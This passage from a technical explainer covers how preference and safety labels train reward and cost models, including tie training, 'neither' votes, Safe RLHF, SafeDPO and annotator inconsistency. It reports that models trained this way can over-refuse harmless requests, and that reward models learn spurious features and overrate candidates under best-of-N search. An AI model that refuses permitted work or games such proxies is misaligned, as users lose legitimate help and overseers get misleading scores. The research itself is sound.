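HelpSteer2 also has separate helpfulness ratings, which can be used to check what labellers meant by their preference strengths. Preference strength had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between the two responses' ratings. The ratings differed by one point in 58.0% of slight preferences and by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of strong preferences.

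On a scale from 1 to 5, two answers can differ by 3 points only if the better one scores 4 or 5, so a strong preference in this dataset almost always meant that the winner was good. A slight preference was much less informative about the winner's quality, because a one-point difference could mean 5 against 4 or 2 against 1. Discarding slight preferences from such data would probably remove many pairs with a poor winner, even though the rule depends only on the gap in scores.

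Whether this works for harm depends on how much of the scale lies below the harm threshold. On MOOVE's harmlessness scale, only −1 and −2 counted as failures, so if two answers differed by more than one point, the better one had to be acceptable. But harmful answers can differ in severity more than that scale can show. A labeller who compares a rude remark with a death threat may reasonably call the remark "much better" and still find it unacceptable.

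### Using ties to teach a model what to ignore

Ties can also make a reward model less likely to favour features that often accompany good answers but don't make them good. If complete answers tend to be long, for example, the model may start to reward length for its own sake. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calls these features spurious and proposes "tie training" to reduce their influence. A developer adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in such features, then picks the recorded winner of each pair at random.

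Random labels don't cancel out when the model scores one of two equally good answers higher. Suppose it scores the longer answer 1 point higher. A label in that answer's favour pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.269, but a label against it pushes them together with a force of 0.731. On average, random labels push the scores together as much as a half-label would. The lead can only come from features on which the answers differ, so those features lose influence.

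Moya and colleagues prove that tie training reduces the influence of spurious features under several assumptions:

- A score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and training changes only the weights.
- People's preferences depend only on the features that determine an answer's value, so changing a spurious feature doesn't change which answer they prefer.
- Differences between scores stay small enough for a simple approximation of the loss to hold.
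- The answers in each tie match on every feature that determines value and differ on at least one spurious feature.

The theorem also needs bounds on the features and weights, limits on how much the data can change after training, and a further regularity condition. In the simplest case, where the spurious features all vary equally and independently, the result is

Remaining weight / original weight ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

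Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the average squared difference in a spurious feature between the two answers in an ordinary pair, and σ² is the same average for ties. If a quarter of the pairs are ties and σ² is five times λ, the remaining weight is at most 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25), or 37.5% of the original.

*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that tie training reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If longer answers win more often in the ordinary pairs, those pairs still push the model towards longer answers. The paper's method instead takes pairs that differ only in style and labels the answer the bias disfavours as preferred, with a weight chosen to cancel the bias at the start of training. This requires the developer to know the direction of the bias. Tie training doesn't require that knowledge, so it can reduce the influence of a feature that nobody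 has thought to measure, provided the answers in some of the ties differ in that feature.

In their most realistic test, Moya and colleagues trained a small Llama model to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. Lobby size, building age and similar details were irrelevant, but the researchers made them correlate with quality in the training data. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time when that correlation held, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it. After they added ties between hotels of nearly equal value that differed sharply in the irrelevant details, the figures in the same three conditions were 92%, 83% and 87%.

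The extra pairs gave the second model more training data, which could explain part of the gain. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, reply that the kind of tie mattered too. Training on the same number of ties whose irrelevant details differed little gave only 77% accuracy on the reversed test. Their results with simpler models also suggest that more ordinary pairs would not have helped. When they increased the number of pairs from 2,000 to 128,000, accuracy on a reversed test stayed at about 25%.

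Their argument also gives developers a reason not to force a choice between near-equal answers. A labeller who must pick one may choose by length, tone or another irrelevant feature. If labellers pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the ordinary loss trains the model to score the longer one log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher for length alone. If these pairs were recorded as ties and given balanced labels, the model would learn to score both answers equally.

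Ties between two bad answers could be as useful for teaching a model to judge harm as ties between two good ones. If a model has learned to reward polite wording in instructions for a crime, training it on ties between polite and blunt instructions that are equally dangerous should weaken that preference. This could help it judge harm across many prompts, though the hotel experiment doesn't test that.

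### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties teach a model more than others. A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), shows that the push from a tie is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is now the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, so the push is zero when the scores are equal. Under an added assumption about how the answers in the ties vary, the expected benefit of a tie is proportional to m × tanh(m/2). A tie with a score difference of 2 should help about 3.3 times as much as one with a difference of 1. The researchers recommend choosing the ties whose answers the model scores most differently, and report that this achieves similar results with fewer ties than choosing at random.

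The method is risky if some ties are false. A good model will score two answers far apart when one is really much worse, so a developer who looks for ties with large score differences will tend to pick these false ties. *Selective Tie Learning* reduces this risk by constructing each tie, changing only irrelevant features of a preferred answer, but a developer who takes ties from human votes doesn't have this protection.

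Tie training is also limited by how well labellers can judge whether two answers are equal. In the comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a reader described a developer who can't observe whether an answer is good, only whether it looks good after careful inspection. According to the reply, tie training can't take a model beyond that standard, but it can still reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance. If careful labellers miss a danger, they may mark a dangerous answer and a safe one as equal, and training would then teach the model to ignore the danger.

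### When "slightly better" means "neither"

Preference strength closely matches ratings in HelpSteer2, which is good evidence that "slightly better" usually means a small gap when people judge helpfulness. It is weaker evidence about harm, because the data contained no unsafe answers. A labeller comparing a cruel insult with a much crueller one may not want to call either "much better", and may choose the weakest preference to object to both. Anthropic's 2022 instructions for the helpfulness task encouraged something similar.

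Every method in this section would treat that objection as a small gap. For the insults with true scores of −1 and −4, discarding weak preferences would drop the pair. Training toward a probability of 0.75 would target a score gap of 1.10 instead of 3. A margin loss would use a margin of 1 instead of 3, and a strength-weighted loss would give the pair a third of the weight it should have. If the labeller pressed "tie" instead, both a half-label and tie training would push the scores toward equality, and tie training could also teach the model that the extra cruelty is irrelevant.

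The mistake can make a model's failures more severe. Suppose again that, before training, a model gives a kind reply 20% of the time, the milder insult 30% and the crueller insult 50%. Suppose also that β is 1 and that training doesn't change the kind reply's share, so the model still insults people 80% of the time. The crueller insult's share falls to about 6% if DPO learns the true lead of 3, but only to about 29% if it learns a lead of 1.10.

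## Adding a harm threshold to comparison data

A judgment that both answers in a pair are bad should lower both scores, but none of the comparison losses described so far can do this. Two other methods can. One adds "neither" as a third option that labellers can choose over both answers. The other asks labellers whether each answer is safe, as well as which is less harmful. Both methods give the scores a zero point, but it depends on people's judgments of what is acceptable, which can change with the wording of a question.

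### "Neither" as a third option

Economists who model shopping call the decision to buy nothing the outside option. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, use the same idea in a reward model, giving the rejection of all answers a score of its own, r_0:

P(A wins) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_0))

P(neither) = exp(r_0) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_0))

Only the differences between the three scores matter, so a developer can set r_0 to 0. A positive score then means that labellers would accept the answer more often than not if they saw it alone. The table applies the formula to the two pairs from the first section (the advice about bleach and the methods for reading a partner's messages).

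| Pair | Better answer wins | Worse answer wins | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable (2, 1) | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Unacceptable (−1, −2) | 24.5% | 9.0% | 66.5% |

Among people who name a winner, 73.1% pick the better answer in both rows, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The last column distinguishes the pairs. Adding a constant to both answers' scores now changes the prediction, because r_0 stays fixed.

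A "neither" vote lowers each answer's score by that answer's probability of winning. For the acceptable pair, the scores would fall by 0.665 and 0.245, a large correction. For the unacceptable pair, they would fall by only 0.245 and 0.090, because the model already gave "neither" a probability of 0.665. If someone instead picks the better answer in the unacceptable pair, its score rises by 0.755 and the other's falls by 0.090, so the midpoint of the two scores goes up.

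The formula handles severity less well. With the two insults at −1 and −4, a "neither" vote lowers the milder one's score by 0.265 and the crueller one's by 0.013, which narrows the gap between them. If labellers behave as the formula predicts, about 27% will still vote for the milder insult, and those votes will maintain the gap. But if labellers must press "neither" whenever both answers are unacceptable, nobody will vote for either insult, and the data will contain no evidence that one is worse. Asking for the comparison before asking about acceptability, as some market researchers do, would avoid this.

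### What the formula assumes

Rho and Lee assume that a labeller's impression of each option is its score plus an independent random error, and that the labeller picks whichever option seems best. The errors are not independent when two answers are nearly the same, as they often are in Anthropic's red-team data. The formula gives a 27% chance that a labeller accepts a single answer with a score of −1. With two near-copies of that answer, the chance of accepting one of them rises to 42%, although the second copy is no reason to be more lenient. Rho and Lee call independence a tolerable approximation for answers to one prompt, and say that strongly related answers would need a richer model.

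The formula also puts the answers and "neither" on one scale, so whatever makes an answer win must also make it acceptable. Suppose labellers choose the more useful answer but reject answers for being harmful. They would choose a detailed recipe for a poison over a vague one, but they would also reject the detailed one more often. Its score would have to be both higher and lower than the vague recipe's, which is impossible. To measure harm, the developer has to ask about harm in both the comparison and the rejection.

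In Rho and Lee's version, the threshold can differ from prompt to prompt, because people demand more from an answer to a factual question than from a creative one. That makes sense for quality, but a harm threshold shouldn't drop because the request is creative. The threshold can also move over time, as it may have for the Chatbot Arena voters Chen and colleagues studied, and that would change every score measured from it.

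Finally, developers have to keep the votes in their original proportions. Suppose "neither" gets 20% of votes and each answer gets 40%. Resampling the data so that each outcome makes up a third would lower every learned score by log 2, or 0.69, so an answer with a true score of 0.5 would seem unacceptable. Removing the "neither" votes, as NVIDIA did, is the extreme case. The loss then keeps falling as both scores rise together, so the data no longer determine where zero lies.

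### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the formula with simulated labels. A small language model wrote two continuations of the opening of a film review, and a sentiment classifier scored each from −1 to 1, with positive scores counting as acceptable. The researchers added random errors of the kind the formula assumes to the scores and recorded whichever option came out highest. The labels were so noisy that the simulated labeller would reject both continuations only 58% of the time even if both had the worst possible score.

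They trained a reward model with 270 million parameters on 10,000 such choices, then used it to pick the best of several continuations for each of 1,000 new openings. With one candidate per opening, the model scored 104 unacceptable continuations as acceptable. With 32 candidates, average quality improved, but these mistakes rose to 210. Searching through more candidates tends to find ones the model overrates. If each bad continuation had a 5% chance of scoring above zero by mistake, at least one of 32 would do so 81% of the time.

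So a filter needs more than a zero point. Rho and Lee raised the cutoff as the number of candidates grew, to 0.60 for 16 and 0.75 for 32. With these stricter cutoffs and up to two batches of 16, the mistakes fell from 210 to 63, and average quality dropped only from 0.486 to 0.466. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn an acceptability threshold from "neither" votes that follow the formula, but not whether people's votes about harm would follow it.

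### Separate questions in PKU-SafeRLHF

A labeller can avoid the conflict between ranking two answers and rejecting both by doing each separately. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, built a large public dataset this way. It has 265,000 question-and-answer pairs from 44,600 prompts, each with a label of safe or unsafe. Annotators checked each one against 19 kinds of harm, and an answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They also gave unsafe answers one of three severity levels:

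- Minor harm has a slight or limited effect, breaks no law and needs only simple personal measures to put right.
- Moderate harm can seriously injure or even kill individuals, and calls for professional or government help.
- Severe harm affects groups on a large scale, and recovery takes national or international resources.

The dataset also has 166,800 comparisons. In one version, annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and in another they made a single overall choice. Under the instructions, annotators should rank two answers at the same severity level unless they are very similar, because the answers can still differ in safety. In one published example, both answers explain how to break into a government database. Annotators labelled both unsafe and severe, called the first more helpful, and called the second less harmful. The record therefore shows that both answers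 were bad and also how they ranked, which a both-bad vote would have left out.

The levels are too coarse for some comparisons. The guidelines list verbally attacking someone as an example of minor harm, so the two insults about a user's photo could both be rated minor. The crueller one might count as moderate if an annotator thought it could cause lasting depression.

### The Safe RLHF cost model

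Safety labels only affect training if the loss uses them. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, train a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a separate cost model on the harmlessness data. A higher cost means more harm. The cost model's loss for a pair is

Loss = log(1 + exp(−(C_more − C_less))) + log(1 + exp(−s_more × C_more)) + log(1 + exp(−s_less × C_less))

C_more and C_less are the costs of the more and less harmful answers. Each s is +1 if annotators labelled the corresponding answer unsafe and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and the costs of safe answers below it.

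Dai and colleagues interpret the label terms as comparisons with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe. This imaginary answer has the same role as "neither" in the third-option formula, but the label terms compare each real answer with it separately, so a rejection doesn't replace the comparison between the two real answers.

The table shows how one training step changes each answer's cost when annotators label both answers in a pair unsafe. In one case the cost model wrongly puts both answers below zero, and in the other it correctly puts both above zero. A plus sign means the step raises the cost.

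| Current costs (more harmful, less harmful) | Push from the comparison | Push from the labels | Total push | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, −2 | +0.269, −0.269 | +0.731, +0.881 | +1.000, +0.612 | 3.753 |
| 2, 1 | +0.269, −0.269 | +0.119, +0.269 | +0.388, 0.000 | 0.753 |

The comparison has the same effect in both rows because the gap is 1 in both. In the first row, the labels have a larger effect than the comparison, so both costs rise. In the second, the comparison lowers the less harmful answer's cost by as much as the label raises it, so that cost stays the same while the more harmful answer's cost still rises. If annotators had labelled both answers safe, the second row's costs would have fallen by 0.612 and 1.000.

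The labels and the comparisons don't measure quite the same thing, though. If the model were trained on the labels alone, an answer's cost would settle at the log odds that an annotator calls it unsafe. A mild slur that 99% of annotators call unsafe would get a cost of 4.6, while a lethal mistake about a medicine that only 60% notice would get 0.4. Comparisons can correct the order of answers to the same prompt, but the slur and the mistake answer different prompts, so they are never compared. The severity levels in PKU-SafeRLHF could help, but the loss doesn't use them.

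Ji and colleagues checked where zero falls in practice by having people grade answers for safety on a short scale, with 3 or lower meaning unsafe. A cost of zero corresponded to the boundary between grades 3 and 4. They present this as encouraging for a model trained by ranking, but the safety labels are what fix the zero. (The formula printed in their paper has only the label terms, although the text describes them as an addition to the comparison.)

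### How a cost changes the language model

To train the language model, Dai and colleagues maximise its average helpfulness reward on condition that its average cost, plus a safety margin d, is no more than zero. In effect, each answer's score becomes

Score = R − λC

where R is the reward, C is the cost, and λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under. For a fixed λ, adding a constant to the cost of every answer to one prompt would change nothing, as with any reward. The zero point matters because it determines how high λ has to go. The safety labels also help in a second way. If annotators label kind replies safe on many prompts, the network can learn to give a kind reply a low cost even on a prompt where they only ever saw insults.

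In the earlier example, a model answers a question about a user's photo with a kind reply, a milder insult or a crueller one. Suppose the cost model scores these replies −1, 1 and 4, all three are equally helpful, β is 1, and the limit applies to this prompt alone. The average cost starts at 2.1.

| | Before training | Average cost of 0 | Average cost of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind reply | 20% | 63% | 78% |
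| Milder insult | 30% | 29% | 20% |
| Crueller insult | 50% | 8% | 2% |
| Harmful replies in total | 80% | 37% | 22% |

When training used only the comparison between the insults, nothing determined the kind reply's probability. With a threshold, training moves probability from both insults to the kind reply. But a limit on the average cost still lets the model insult more than a third of users, because the kind replies offset the insults. Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but they limited the average instead because they found the stricter condition hard to enforce. The last column shows the result of setting d to 0.5.

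*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that meeting the limit during training doesn't guarantee that the finished model will meet it, and replaces the plain limit with one that should hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which would make it harder for many safe answers to offset a few terrible ones. The second paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model writes. None of these methods would catch a harmful answer that the cost model scores as safe.

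### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, and ran three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, researchers attacked the current model to find new prompts. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, the method reduced the share of answers that crowd workers judged harmful from 53.08% for Alpaca to 2.45% for the final model.

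The same people also compared the models' answers in pairs. The final model led Alpaca by 238 Elo points on harmlessness, which implies it would win about 80% of comparisons. That lead alone is consistent with a harm rate of 2% or of 50%. Because Alpaca was easy to improve, the reduction in harm is less informative about stronger models. The workers' judgments also came from the same project that supplied the training labels.

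Both parts of the cost model seem to matter. When Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, harmlessness improved much less, according to GPT-4's comparisons. They also tried seven fixed values of λ, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as adjusting λ did.

Ji and colleagues report that models trained on separate judgments beat their starting points on harmlessness in 86.5%, 94.0% and 92.5% of comparisons, compared with 86.1%, 88.6% and 86.8% for models trained on single overall choices. The first group used Safe RLHF and the second used standard RLHF, so the difference may come from the data, the training method or both.

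### Newer methods that discard or reorder unsafe pairs

SafeDPO, a 2025 method, adapts this approach to DPO and needs no cost model. According to *Suan* (Cherednichenko and Klypa, 2026), SafeDPO swaps the winner and loser if the winner is unsafe and the loser is safe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. *BSO* (2026) notes that the method also has a margin, applied only when exactly one answer is safe, that makes the model favour the safe answer more strongly.

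Discarding pairs of unsafe answers, as other filters do, loses the annotators' ranking of the two insults. If they compared only those two answers for that prompt, a model trained with SafeDPO would have to learn from other prompts that the kind reply is better and that the crueller insult is worse.

*BSO* describes two other methods, CDPO and CAN, that combine helpfulness and safety into one score and use it to decide which answer wins. A pair of unsafe answers can then stay in the data, and if safety has enough weight, the less harmful one wins. But the last step still trains the language model on a winner and a loser, which again leaves out how harmful each answer is.

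Cherednichenko and Klypa trained several open models on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, SafeDPO and their own method, Suan, which adds a penalty for moving either answer's probability far from the reference model's. DPO and SafeDPO both made the models hard to attack, but also made them refuse more harmless requests and write worse answers. Suan largely avoided these problems. SafeDPO's special treatment of unsafe pairs therefore gave it no obvious advantage. The comparison may favour Suan, since the researchers tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other two methods.

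### Can people judge harm consistently?

Every threshold method requires someone to judge which side of the threshold an answer falls on. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many such judgments don't reflect a stable view. People often answer questions they have no opinion about, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

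Part of their evidence comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers used a measure of similarity in meaning to find seven pairs of related prompts. They judged three of these pairs equivalent apart from their wording. Annotators had rated both prompts in these pairs 281 times:

| Difference between an annotator's two ratings | Share of the 281 cases |
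|---|---|
| 15 points or less | 70.8% |
| 16 to 30 points | 12.5% |
| More than 30 points | 16.7% |

In the most extreme case, two prompts used different technical terms to ask for help raising a nuclear reactor's output while defeating its safety systems. One annotator rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0, so a safety label from this person would have depended entirely on the phrasing.

Annotators who were more consistent than average gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the rest, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The errors therefore did not simply cancel out, and a developer who treated everyone's ratings alike would get a more permissive threshold. Screening out careless people in advance would not solve the problem, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among people who had passed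 attention checks and that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted it.

This is a serious objection, though the figures have limits. Only three pairs of prompts were equivalent, so one unusual pair could account for much of the 16.7%. The annotators rated requests, which leave more to guess than answers do. A change in rating from 100 to 65 would count as strongly inconsistent, but with a cutoff at 50 the label would still be "unsafe". The link between consistency and severity may also be partly an artifact of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

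Comparisons are also unstable. In Dai and colleagues' project, annotators agreed on 66.5% of safety judgments, and the cost models put two answers in the right order about 74% to 76% of the time. The same models predicted the safety label correctly 85% to 96% of the time. They seem to have learned whether an answer was safe more easily than which of two answers was safer, at least with written definitions of harm.

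### Making the threshold steadier

Written severity criteria give annotators something to apply besides their first impression. In PKU-SafeRLHF, crowd workers and researchers agreed 83.8% of the time, but the workers had seen labels suggested by GPT-4, which could have produced some of that agreement. Ji and colleagues trained a classifier on the labels, and it separated safe from unsafe answers with 93% accuracy. But it correctly classified only 47% of the answers labelled as minor harm, compared with 85% for moderate harm. Criteria seem to work less well for minor harm, which is where the threshold lies.

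Using several raters helps if their mistakes are independent. If each rater mislabels an answer 20% of the time, a majority of five is wrong only 6% of the time. A cost model averages over errors similarly. With 20% of labels wrong at random, an unsafe answer's cost would settle at 1.39 from the labels alone, which is too low but still above zero. But if an answer's wording leads 60% of raters to miss a danger, a majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and adding raters makes errors more likely. Showing different raters the same content in different words would at least reveal the problem.

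A third remedy is to include reference items that raters have judged with special care. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) does this for paintings. It fits Davidson's tie formula to experts' comparisons and penalizes scores for the reference paintings that differ from experts' separate ratings of them. The ratings run from 1 to 5, and the method subtracts 3 from each, so a score of zero means the middle of the scale. The comparisons then place the other paintings relative to the reference paintings.

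For harm, the reference items would be answers close to the threshold, real versions of the imaginary boundary answer in Safe RLHF. Labellers would say whether each new answer was more or less harmful than one of these. This would mean comparing answers to different prompts, such as one about bleach and one about a partner's messages, which is harder than comparing two answers to the same prompt. Some harms, such as a rude joke and a leaked address, may not be comparable at all. A developer could instead write a borderline answer for each prompt, but that would be much more expensive.
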